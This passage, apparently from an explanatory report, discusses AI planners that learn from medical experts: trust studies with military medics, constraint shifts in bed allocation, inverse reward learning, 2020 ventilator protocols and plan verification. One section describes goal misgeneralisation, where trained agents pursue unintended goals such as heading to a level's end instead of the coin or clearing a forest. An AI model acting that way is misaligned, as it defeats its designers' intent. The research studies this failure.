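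In the first test, people and models chose between two patients in each of 14 pairs. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. People departed from the majority choice in 17% of their answers. Models answered the same questions 60 times and departed from their own most common choices in only 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of their answers.

The human figure mostly measures disagreement between people, whereas each model's figure measures how much one system varies. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital would probably put all its questions to a single model, which would hide reasonable disagreement. For a planner meant to match one surgeon, the more relevant comparison is with how often that surgeon changes her own answer.

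Some models were consistent because they followed rigid priorities. In a second test with 28 pairs, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally put age before drinking, but would sometimes choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Models that repeated their answers didn't always have stable preferences. When the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the original 14 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none.

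Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on each person's next 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, or from 45% to 66% when people could also choose to flip a coin. A decision tree, a much simpler model trained only on the same data, reached 78% without the coin option and 64% with it. The language model's general knowledge therefore seems to have added little on cases that consist of three numbers per patient.

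None of the models chose to flip the coin before fine-tuning. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases where the person flipped the coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning doesn't fully restore human-like uncertainty.

Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering. If people flipped a coin in 30% of their answers, as they did in one of McElfresh and colleagues' experiments, a model that predicted coin flips at random would be wrong in 70% of those predictions. The fine-tuned models may have done little better. Dickerson and colleagues also tried showing models examples of an individual's choices, but the models failed to recover that person's preferences. Their fine-tuned models learned how this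 group tends to choose, but a planner that copies a particular surgeon would need to learn how she differs from the group.

### Do medics trust a model that decides as they do?

In the Moment tests whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that shares their attributes. Cohn and colleagues had 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics work through triage problems, then showed them other decision-makers' choices without revealing whether each decision-maker was human or AI. Some choices came from steered language models, and others from a system that retrieved past decisions by people with a similar profile. The participants rated their trust in each decision-maker and said whether they would delegate to it. Alignment scores did not significantly predict trust for either of the two attributes tested.

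For their next study, the researchers shortened the scenarios and added estimates of how severe each casualty's injuries were. Alignment now predicted trust for the priority on saving lives, but not clearly for quality of life. When they rescored the same data with their new method, alignment predicted trust for both. The new method may well be better, but researchers who try several ways of scoring one dataset are more likely to find a relationship by chance. A new group of participants would provide a fairer test.

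McVay and colleagues report a larger study with 64 military medical personnel. Most were probably combat medics, who made up 52 of the 75 people recruited. The researchers measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by an AI steered to be like them, one steered to be unlike them, and an unsteered baseline. Alignment predicted trust, with a correlation of .22 for single attributes and .23 for several at once, but it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust.

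When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time. This doesn't show that they would rather delegate to the aligned AI than make the decision themselves. The slides list two researchers from Kitware, which built AI decision-makers for the programme, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025. Its main finding, given in the title, is the same, and it also concerns decisions on which experts disagree, such as triage.

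People without medical training also put more trust in decision-makers who agree with them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 people from Reddit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After making a triage choice, each participant saw a synthetic decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched.

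Smith and colleagues also varied whether the decision-maker explained itself. Their statistics don't support their claim that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the decision. The interaction between agreement and explanation was not significant, and if anything, explanations helped more when participants disagreed.

British researchers have repeated the tests with medics. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 news story from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), they ran the trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton in October 2025. The researchers measured the medics' merit focus, affiliation focus, and priorities for quality of life and number of lives, first on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. The medics then reviewed decisions by an AI that was either aligned or misaligned with them, and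 learned only afterwards that it wasn't a person. The story gives no results.

The programme's second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where a defender might have to choose between keeping a service running and shutting it down to protect confidential data. Kitware describes the target as raising people's preference for aligned AI over a baseline from 60% to 85%, but Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as raising the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. These goals are different because someone might prefer the aligned AI every time and still not want either system to defend a network. McVay and colleagues' 85% result meets the preference target, but in medicine. Neither Kitware page gives results for cybersecurity.

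### What a profile leaves out

An attribute profile describes what a medic values much better than what she notices. The triage problems include a description of what is wrong with each casualty, and those in Cohn and colleagues' later study also include estimates of how severe the injuries are. Supplying this information is a sensible way to isolate her values, but it leaves her ability to notice injuries untested. A medic may be good at her job mainly because she can spot that a quiet casualty is bleeding internally. An AI with her profile would share her priorities but would not notice the bleeding.

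The attributes also cover only values that researchers could name in advance. We could estimate how much they miss by adapting Spangher and colleagues' method, training a model directly on a medic's decisions and comparing its predictions in new cases with those based on her profile. The difference would be her own articulability gap, but measuring it would take far more than a dozen decisions.

McVay and colleagues tested whether the profiles predict behaviour in a freer setting, an open virtual-reality emergency. They report that attributes predicted the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties, and how they responded to threats. This suggests that the attributes measure more than how people answer multiple-choice questions. But the slides don't give effect sizes, and an attribute can help predict treatment order while leaving most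 of the variation in it unexplained.

A fixed list of options also excludes improvisation. A medic alone with two bleeding casualties might tell a soldier with a broken wrist to press on one of the wounds. Ravichandran and colleagues' system can't make that decision unless someone has already listed it as an option. They hope to extend the system to more open-ended cases.

### When the medic is wrong

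*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether it is rational to delegate to an agent depends on its accuracy and the actions available to it, as well as on its values. A medic might reasonably prefer an AI whose priorities differ slightly from hers if it is much better at judging who will survive.

The trust studies didn't test whether patients would do better under an aligned AI. This is hard to measure because the scenarios have no agreed right answer, but a medic can still be wrong about the facts. If she consistently underestimates burns, she may trust an AI that makes the same mistake. An AI that sometimes disagrees with her might be more useful as a second opinion. The call workers in Allegheny County improved on a faulty risk score because their judgement differed from it.

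Matching a model to one expert can also reproduce her prejudices. Cohn and colleagues warn that an AI aligned with someone who puts great weight on quality of life might give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. Using merit or affiliation to set priorities also raises a legal problem, because the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic's loyalty to her unit could therefore matter at most when medical need is equal. Dstl's question about affiliation did concern casualties with comparable injuries.

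Cohn and colleagues recommend that individual profiles complement official standards without overriding them. A planner could do this by ranking casualties by protocol first and using the profile only to break ties, much as Freedman and colleagues used the public's preferences in kidney exchange. This would limit the harm a biased profile could do, but also how much of the medic's judgement the planner could use.

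Somebody would still have to choose whose profile to use. Dstl hopes an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners so they can treat larger groups of casualties more quickly. If the medic's judgement is good, it would benefit many more patients than she could treat herself, but any bias in it would also affect all of them.

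## Why a learned rule can fail when constraints change

A planner can match every decision an expert has on record and still make a decision the expert would reject when a hospital ward loses two beds. A change in resources, limits or rules after the planner has learned from experts is a constraint shift. It is risky because several rules can fit the same record perfectly and differ only under limits the record doesn't cover.

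### Four beds and five patients

Suppose a ward has four beds, and a doctor scores five patients for urgency and for how much admission would improve their survival:

| Patient | Survival gain | Urgency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 0 |

She admits A, B and C and leaves one bed empty. At least three rules lead to this decision:

- *Gain rule:* rank patients by survival gain and keep one bed free.
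- *Urgency rule:* rank patients by urgency and keep one bed free.
- *Cutoff rule:* admit anyone with a gain of at least 3, best first.

With a different number of beds, the rules come apart:

| Beds | Gain rule | Urgency rule | Cutoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | A, C |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 6 | All five | All five | A, B, C |

Records from more days with four beds would narrow down which of the three rules the doctor follows. If four patients with gains above 3 arrived on the same day, the cutoff rule would fill the ward, while the other two rules would still leave a bed empty. But no record from the four-bed ward shows whether the doctor would give up the spare bed in a crisis that left her with only two beds.

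Rules that blend the two goals also fit. Suppose a rule scores each patient by their gain plus $\theta$ times their urgency, and keeps one bed free. A, B and C outscore D and E for any $\theta \ge 0$. With two beds, the only available place goes to A if $\theta$ is below 0.5, to C if it is between 0.5 and 1, and to B if it is above 1. A doctor who cares about both goals might therefore choose C, who does not come first under any of the three rules.

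### One record, many objectives

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, calls this problem degeneracy: a large set of objectives can make the same behaviour optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes the extreme case, an objective that gives every outcome a reward of zero and therefore fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the objective under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a single objective but adds no information about the expert.

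Collecting more of the same data wouldn't identify the expert's objective. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many objectives would still fit an unlimited supply of expert demonstrations. They also explain that this often does no harm, because a planner that stays in the conditions it learned from can use any objective that leads to the right decisions there.

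The harm comes when conditions change. Suppose a hospital often sends patients home early, and 10% of them come back. Keeping a patient in is worth 0.5. Here are two objectives that would both explain the early discharges:

| | Stays well | Comes back | Average if 10% come back | Average if 50% come back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible objective | 1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Perverse objective | 0 | 8 | 0.8 | 4 |

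Suppose one planner has a sensible objective and another has a perverse one that counts a readmission as a success. At first, both objectives give an early discharge a value of 0.8, so both planners recommend it. Then the city cuts home nursing, and half the patients come back. The first planner now keeps patients in the hospital, while the second continues to send them home early.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the likely results of an action change, an objective that fitted the old data perfectly could give that action any value. Their proof assumes that the objective can score what happens after an action as well as the action itself. If the change leads to situations the expert never faced, such as a ward with two beds, the learned objective depends mostly on the built-in tendencies of the learning program.

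Any hospital manager would reject an objective that rewards readmissions, because she knows what hospitals are for and didn't learn it from the discharge records.

### Values or mistakes?

Keeping the bed empty might also be a mistake. The doctor may value having a bed in reserve, or she may want to treat as many people as possible but overestimate how often emergencies arrive at night.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write a person's policy as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is what she wants and $p$ is how she turns it into decisions, including her mistakes. They show that for any policy and any $R$, some $p$ connects the two, so some very strange pairs of $p$ and $R$ fit the policy as well as the sensible ones. For example, a doctor who wanted her patients to die but always chose the worst way to bring it about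 would behave exactly like one who wanted them to live and chose well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails here. The murderous but inept doctor is about as simple to describe as the good one, and one of the simplest explanations is that the doctor wants nothing and simply acts as she does.

Watching her on more wards may not help either, because she could make the same mistake on each. If she keeps a bed free on wards with two, four and six beds, she may in each case value the free bed or overestimate emergencies.

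Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs some assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply. For example, we might assume that if the doctor starts filling the bed after seeing the arrival figures, she was mistaken before. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time, and often agree. The proof therefore rules out learning values from the record alone, but not with help from people who know the job.

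### What the spare bed is worth

If the doctor leaves the bed empty deliberately, she may be following a regulation or making her own choice. If she is choosing based on survival gains, her decision shows only that she values the spare bed at more than the 2 points E would have gained. With two beds, keeping one free would mean that C misses a 5-point gain. She would give C the bed if she valued keeping it free at 3 points, but not if she valued it at 10. If a regulation requires a free bed, she has to keep one free however she values it.

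A planner might break the law in a crisis if it treats the regulation as a preference. If it treats a preference as a regulation, it might refuse C an empty bed that the doctor would have given up.

The cutoff of 3 is just as ambiguous. Perhaps the scores leave out the risk of catching an infection in hospital, and patients who would gain less than 3 are better off at home. In that case the cutoff should stay the same however many beds there are. But it may be a rule of thumb that the doctor developed because beds were short.

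Economists call the value of one more unit of a scarce resource its shadow price, and this kind of cutoff roughly estimates it. With three beds to fill, any cutoff above 2 and no higher than 4 selects A, B and C. With two beds, the cutoff has to be above 4. With six beds, nobody needs to be turned away.

A cutoff of 3 therefore suits the level of scarcity under which the doctor learned it. On a two-bed ward where patients arrive one at a time, she might admit B and C in the morning and have no bed left for A in the afternoon. On a six-bed ward, she would refuse E while three beds were empty. She might well keep applying the cutoff out of habit for the first few weeks. A planner that predicted her perfectly during that time would copy decisions she would reject once she noticed the problem.

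### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

AI researchers call a similar failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a system competently pursuing an unintended goal in new conditions, despite correct feedback in training. The definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the system to have desires. A system that breaks down or acts at random doesn't count.

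*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a well-known example from a video game. The program was rewarded only for collecting a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had nearly always resulted in collecting the coin.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, with shields it could pick up for protection. The training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

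In another experiment, on scarcity, an agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left. While the agent was still bad at chopping, there were always plenty of trees, so getting better always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a version where a cleared forest couldn't regrow, the agent could not recover.

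Language models can make this kind of error from the examples in a prompt. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early large model, ten worked sums, each with two unknown numbers that it had to get from the user. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied, "What's 6?" Current models would probably manage this sum. But if every example in a planner's prompt came from a four-bed ward, the examples would likewise not show how to plan for a ward with two beds.

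*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased objective may do more harm if it gets better at predicting the results of its actions. For example, if a hospital planner has wrongly learned to put urgency first, a better forecast of arrivals will help it follow that mistaken priority more efficiently.

### When keys stop being scarce

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested agents after reversing which resource was scarce. In the game Keys and Chests, a mouse in a maze collects keys and spends them on opening chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wasted time. Agents trained on a random mix of mazes made this mistake unless about 10% of the training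 mazes had the reversed numbers. In a simpler game about finding cheese, 1% was enough.

Standard training can miss the problem because it optimizes the average score. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the training mazes are reversed. Failing all the reversed mazes lowers an agent's average by at most .01, so training that stops within .01 of the best possible average may never correct the fault.

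Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that concentrate training on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short. This shortfall is called regret:

$$G(\pi, m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', m) - V(\pi, m)$$

Here $V(\pi, m)$ is the average score of policy $\pi$ in maze $m$, and the maximum is the best score any policy could get there. Given the exact best score for each maze, the researchers' most flexible method worked even if only one training maze in 100,000 was reversed. When the method instead estimated the best score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests. Agents rarely got a high score by luck when chests were few, so the estimates were too low.

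The method would be harder for a hospital to use than for the mouse's trainers, because it requires a reliable score even in rare cases. Somebody must already know what the doctor would want when there are two beds.

### Varied demonstrations and cautious planners

Longer games fixed the problem with the shields because they included a wider range of situations. Hospitals can also seek varied demonstrations. One day with three beds and the same five patients would distinguish the ward's three rules. The doctor would admit A and C under the gain rule, B and C under the urgency rule, and A, B and C under the cutoff rule.

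*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) proves that demonstrations from sufficiently different environments can reveal an expert's objective almost completely, provided the expert's choices contain a known kind of randomness. But Armstrong and Mindermann's objection still applies if the expert makes systematic mistakes.

The demonstrations also have to cover different constraints. A planner may learn less about a two-bed ward from ten thousand patients on a four-bed ward than from one week when a burst pipe closed half the rooms. A planner trained for average accuracy could ignore that week, as the agents ignored the rare mazes, so its designers would need to give the week extra weight. They should also ask the doctor whether she stands by her decisions from that week, since she may have been improvising.

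If someone has written the planner's objective by hand, *inverse reward design* offers another kind of protection. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. The probability that her true weights are $w$, given that she wrote $\tilde{w}$ for situation $\tilde{M}$, is:

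$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}$ describes the behaviour that the written weights produce in that situation, so $w^{\top}\tilde{\phi}$ is how good this behaviour would be if the true weights were $w$. The number $\beta$ is larger if the designer is better at writing objectives, and $P(w)$ is how plausible $w$ was to begin with. Dividing by $\tilde{Z}(w)$ accounts for how well other objectives she could have written would have done.

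In one test, a designer writes an objective for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt, but the robot then meets lava, which she hadn't considered. The training map had no lava, so the robot would have behaved the same way there whatever weight the objective gave to lava. The robot therefore can't rule out that lava is terrible, so it plans for the worst plausible case and goes around. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written objective literally, though both did worse when they relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for something safe.

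A cautious ward planner with two beds, one of them kept free, could compare each choice with the best available on urgency and gain. Admitting A falls 3 points short on urgency, B falls 2 points short on gain, and C falls 1 point short on each. The planner would pick C if it treated a point of urgency and a point of gain as equal. This limits the damage from misreading the doctor, but C is a compromise that she might think is wrong.

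Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, as well as unfamiliar bad ones. A hospital planner built this way might leave two new beds unused. The method also works badly if none of the weights it considers is close to the true ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions.

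### The ventilator protocols of 2020

In spring 2020, American hospitals faced a possible shortage of ventilators for Covid-19 patients. *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State* (Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues, 2020) found public guidelines for rationing ventilators in 26 states. Committees wrote these rules, so they aren't direct evidence about trained planners. But the rules relied on a score developed in ordinary times, and the pandemic changed both how scarce ventilators were and what disease the patients had.

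Fifteen of the guidelines used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), and others used variants of it. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, so the worst possible score is 24. Eleven guidelines also excluded patients with conditions such as metastatic cancer or severe dementia. Six broke ties by favouring younger patients, and five considered who had come first. None mentioned whether anyone had validated it.

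Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, compared three widely imitated systems:

| Developed in | SOFA score for highest priority | SOFA score for lowest priority |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 5 or less | 12 or more |
| New York | 7 or less | 12 or more |
| Maryland | 8 or less | 15 or more |

These systems allowed for different degrees of scarcity. In a severe shortage, only the highest tier would get ventilators, while in a mild one only the lowest tier would go without. But they depended on SOFA predicting survival in the new disease about as well as it had in the old ones.

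*SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) compares how well SOFA scores and age predicted hospital deaths before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. Among 75,601 intensive-care patients from 2014 and 2015, SOFA had an AUC of .735 and age had an AUC of .628. Among 2,648 Covid-19 patients in 2020, SOFA's AUC was .679 and age's was .795. Many guidelines took a SOFA score of 6 or more to mean that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only 33% of the Covid-19 patients with such scores died.

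The two groups weren't fully comparable, because most of the Covid-19 patients were not in intensive care. Among the 642 who were, age still predicted better than SOFA scores, by .698 to .562, though with more uncertainty. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* cites a much larger study of 15,112 patients at 86 American centres, in which SOFA scores from before ventilation also predicted poorly, and worse than age.

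Some of the protocols' faults were unrelated to Covid-19. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the records of critically ill patients without Covid-19. One gave the lowest priority to 4.3% of admissions and the other to 8.9%, and the two selected substantially different patients.

Miller and colleagues found that SOFA overestimated Black patients' risk of dying. In the highest tier of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. Some Black patients in lower tiers therefore probably belonged in the top one. The kidney part of the score seems partly responsible, because it uses creatinine, which tends to be higher in Black patients than in white patients with the same kidney function.

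States revised their triage rules in 2020 mainly for legal reasons, not because predictions had improved. The US Department of Health and Human Services page *Civil Rights and COVID-19* lists agreements with Alabama, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Utah between April and August, after each state had revised or withdrawn its rules. According to Bloomberg Law's *Alabama Takes Down Allegedly Discriminatory Ventilator Guidance* (2020), Alabama's criteria dated from 2010 and allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. A planner trained on decisions made under those criteria could have learned to put such patients last, with nothing in its data to show that the state might withdraw the rule.

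The law also limited the obvious repair, which was to use age, a better predictor of Covid-19 deaths than SOFA. HHS said that each provider would have to justify using age. New York had revised its guidelines more slowly, updating its 2007 draft in 2015 to reflect the public's values and the clinical evidence (Han and Koch, 2020, *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*).

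Researchers are still working out how the protocols would have performed. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that compares eight ways of rationing ventilators, including a lottery and first come, first served. The simulation uses the records of 2,365 patients from a New York hospital system in spring 2020, and rationing begins when patients need more than 250 of the system's 263 ventilators. Walsh and colleagues plan to publish the comparison separately.

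The protocols were hard to program because some of their criteria relied on judgement. To simulate a Maryland protocol, *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* had to turn "death likely within 1 year" into a cutoff on a score based on patients' other illnesses. New York's protocol listed conditions that excluded a patient, then added any other condition that would kill the patient almost immediately despite treatment. Walsh and colleagues found no way to program this last exclusion, which New York had included because the list was only a guide and doctors would have to recognise other such conditions themselves.

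## Testing whether experts would still endorse the plan

Suppose a burst pipe closes five rooms on a labour ward, leaving no room for a woman who has come in for an induction. An AI planner proposes sending her to a hospital across town that has confirmed a bed. The charge nurse would have postponed the induction, as she always does when rooms are short. But the plan looks sensible and includes the journey time and the receiving doctor's name, so she approves it.

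The next morning the charge nurse goes over the case with a colleague. They notice that the woman's baby was small and that the other hospital has no neonatal intensive care. They also notice that a patient who had recovered well from a caesarean could have moved to the postnatal ward that evening, which would have freed a room. The charge nurse now thinks that moving that patient would have been the right plan.

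People may mean three different things when they say that an expert would endorse a plan, and in this case each one favours a different plan:

- *Match:* the planner does what the expert would have done. Postponing the induction passes.
- *Approval:* the expert accepts the plan on seeing it. The transfer passes.
- *Considered endorsement:* the expert accepts the plan after reflection, with the facts and the alternatives in view. Moving the recovering patient passes.

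### Which sense should count

The best goal for a planner is arguably to produce plans that experts would endorse after careful thought. A planner trained to match a nurse's decisions will copy habits she would drop if she thought about them, and one trained to win her approval may learn to write plans that look good only at a glance.

The test takes too long for a ward to run on every decision, though. Going over one evening's plan took two people part of a morning. Whoever picks the facts and alternatives can also steer the result. If the colleague had mentioned that the baby was born healthy, the transfer might have looked wiser than it was, so reviewers should see only what staff could have known at the time. Reflection may also create a preference that wasn't there before. The lung committee's weights changed after its members talked, and nobody could tell whether the members had learned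 something or formed new preferences.

A workable compromise is to measure match and approval on many cases and save reflection for a few. Suppose the nurse decides 200 cases before seeing the planner's proposals. She matches the planner in 160 of them, and when she sees its proposals for the other 40, she accepts 30. She should review those 30 again, because some of the plans will be as good as hers or better, but she will have accepted others without examining them closely. She should also review a small random sample of the 160, because she and the planner could be making the same mistake.

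Researchers don't yet know how much reflection helps people judge AI output. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether giving raters more time is worth the smaller number of ratings, whether they should discuss a case before rating it, and whether pooling several raters' answers, weighted by confidence, would improve the result. The agenda assumes that each output has a quality somebody could in principle know, which fits the question of whether the other hospital could look after a small baby but not the question of how much a second postponement should count against a plan.

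Experts will sometimes still disagree after reflection. Evidence may settle disagreements about facts, but if experts disagree about how much each consideration should count, whoever is responsible for the ward should decide, because the planner's developers have no special authority to do so. Asking each expert whether she could accept a plan, as well as whether she prefers it, is useful because a plan that nine out of ten nurses would accept may be better than one that six love and four refuse to carry out. Agreement between experts is also a sensible standard for judging the planner. Agreeing with a typical nurse 80% of the time is poor if two nurses agree 95% of the time, but about as good as can be expected if they agree 80% of the time.

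Testing a plan is harder when no expert has met the new conditions. A nurse who has never run a ward with half its rooms can only guess what she would do there. She could practise in a simulator first, or the hospital could ask nurses who work on a ward that size all year. She can still judge the parts of the problem she knows, such as how soon a patient can safely move after a caesarean. But if nobody has relevant experience, there may be no expert judgement for the planner to match, and the hospital is choosing a new policy.

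### Taking rooms away

Developers usually test a learned planner on held-out cases, which are recorded decisions they kept out of training. If they hold out a random tenth of last year's shifts, the test shifts will have much the same rooms, staff and rules as the training shifts. A high score then shows that the planner can reproduce decisions made under last year's conditions on that ward.

A better test holds out every shift on which rooms were scarcest. If there are too few of these, researchers can take a real shift, delete three rooms, and ask the nurse to plan it again before she sees the planner's version. The most informative changes are those for which rival explanations of her past decisions predict different choices. For example, two rules that produce the same assignments on a ward with four beds can produce different ones with two.

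Cutting a budget, such as the number of rooms, shows how the planner trades one patient's needs against another's. Lifting a rule, such as the limit of two patients per nurse, shows whether the planner learned it as a limit or as a habit. If it still never gives a nurse a third patient, even when the nurse is experienced and all three patients are resting, it may have learned the habit. Researchers should also make changes that ought to have no effect, such as renumbering the rooms.

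These tests are easy to run and can cover conditions that staff hope never to see. But the nurse knows that no one will suffer if she gets an invented shift wrong, and her answer is still partly a guess about how she would respond to a real one. The tests also can't cover everything. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that finite observations can't generally certify a system's behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. It adds that some restricted systems may still be easy to verify. A planner that can only assign listed nurses to listed rooms is a much better candidate for verification than one that can email other hospitals.

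### What a clean record proves

Suppose the planner gets through $n$ test cases without a single plan that the expert rejects on reflection. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5% of the time satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n = .05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - .05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln .05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

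If none of the $n$ cases in a run fails, the planner's failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The bound is 3% for 100 cases and 1% for 300. Showing that the planner fails less than once in a thousand cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. If one case in the run fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

We may learn little more from 300 decisions across ten shifts than from ten independent decisions, because a planner that misreads a shift can get everything on it wrong. If the planner gets each shift either entirely right or entirely wrong, $n$ is 10 and the bound is 26% (the approximation, which is rough for small $n$, gives 30%). Developers who adjust the planner after seeing its mistakes also need fresh cases, because it may then pass the old ones without having improved on others.

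The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the ward is badly short of rooms on one night in 200 and the planner fails on every such night, the planner would still have a 22% chance of a clean run on 300 random nights, because the test might include no bad nights. To show that it fails on fewer than 1% of bad nights, the hospital would need a clean run of about 300 of them. At one in 200, collecting them would take more than 160 years, so nearly all would have to be simulated.

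*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a more general setting. Independent samples can certify how a system performs on a chosen distribution of requirements, but validity, coverage and shared blind spots remain separate problems. If a nurse and a planner on the labour ward shared a blind spot and both overlooked the small baby, the test would record their agreement as a success.

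### A driver's test for planners

If testers know more about how a planner works, they may need far fewer cases. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for a "driver's test", a small set of questions that could verify whether any agent shares a person's values. They call a policy $\pi'$ $\epsilon$-aligned if, from every situation $s$, it falls no more than $\epsilon$ short of the best result under the person's objective $R$:

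$$V^{*}_{R}(s) - V^{\pi'}_{R}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } s$$

The test only has to answer yes or no, which is easier than working out exactly what the agent's objective is.

Suppose a surgeon's kidney decisions follow a weighted sum of life-years gained and years waited. She settles these four cases, in each of which one patient has waited longer and the other would gain more life:

| Case | Extra years waited | Extra life-years | She chooses | So a year of waiting is worth |
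|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Longer wait | More than 0.5 life-years |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Longer wait | More than 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | More life | Less than 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | More life | Less than 5 |

A planner that gets cases 2 and 3 right must value a year of waiting at between 1 and 3 life-years, so it will also get the other two right. With thousands of possible cases, this can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, because the answers to a few determine the answers to most of the others. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, a robot had to cross an island to reach a goal without entering the water, and two questions about which route it preferred were enough to verify it.

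The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The planner must always choose what is best under its own objective, and that objective must be a weighted sum of the same features the surgeon uses. Suppose a planner follows the rule that nobody waits beyond five years, and considers life-years only when that rule doesn't decide the case. If the waits are 6 and 3 years in case 2, and 4 and 2 years in case 3, it gives the surgeon's answer both times and passes the test. In case 1, with waits of 4 and 0 years, it gives the kidney to the wrong patient.

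Testers also have to be able to ask about preferences or values, because Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if testers can only watch what the planner does. Even a right answer doesn't prove that the planner would give it again in the same situation. If the planner is a language model, the preferences it reports in a questionnaire might also differ from those it follows when it draws up a roster.

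One of their theorems applies directly to constraint shift. Two tests are enough to verify a rational agent, to within $\epsilon$, in every environment with the same possible situations and the same objective, even if the available actions and their consequences differ. In principle this would cover new budgets and many new rules. But the tester must already know the objective, build two specially designed environments, and see what the agent would do in every situation in both. No hospital could do that with a real ward, and if a charge nurse could write down her objective, most of the methods for inferring it would be unnecessary.

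The practical results are more modest. In a driving simulator, with a computer program supplying the "human" preferences, the best tests perfectly separated aligned from misaligned objectives, and one of them needed only six questions. When real people supplied the preferences in a pilot study, the test was right 72% of the time. For allocation, question sets like these are probably most useful for quickly rejecting a planner, because a wrong answer to a well-chosen question is informative even if passing the whole set proves little.

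### Scoring plans against a checklist

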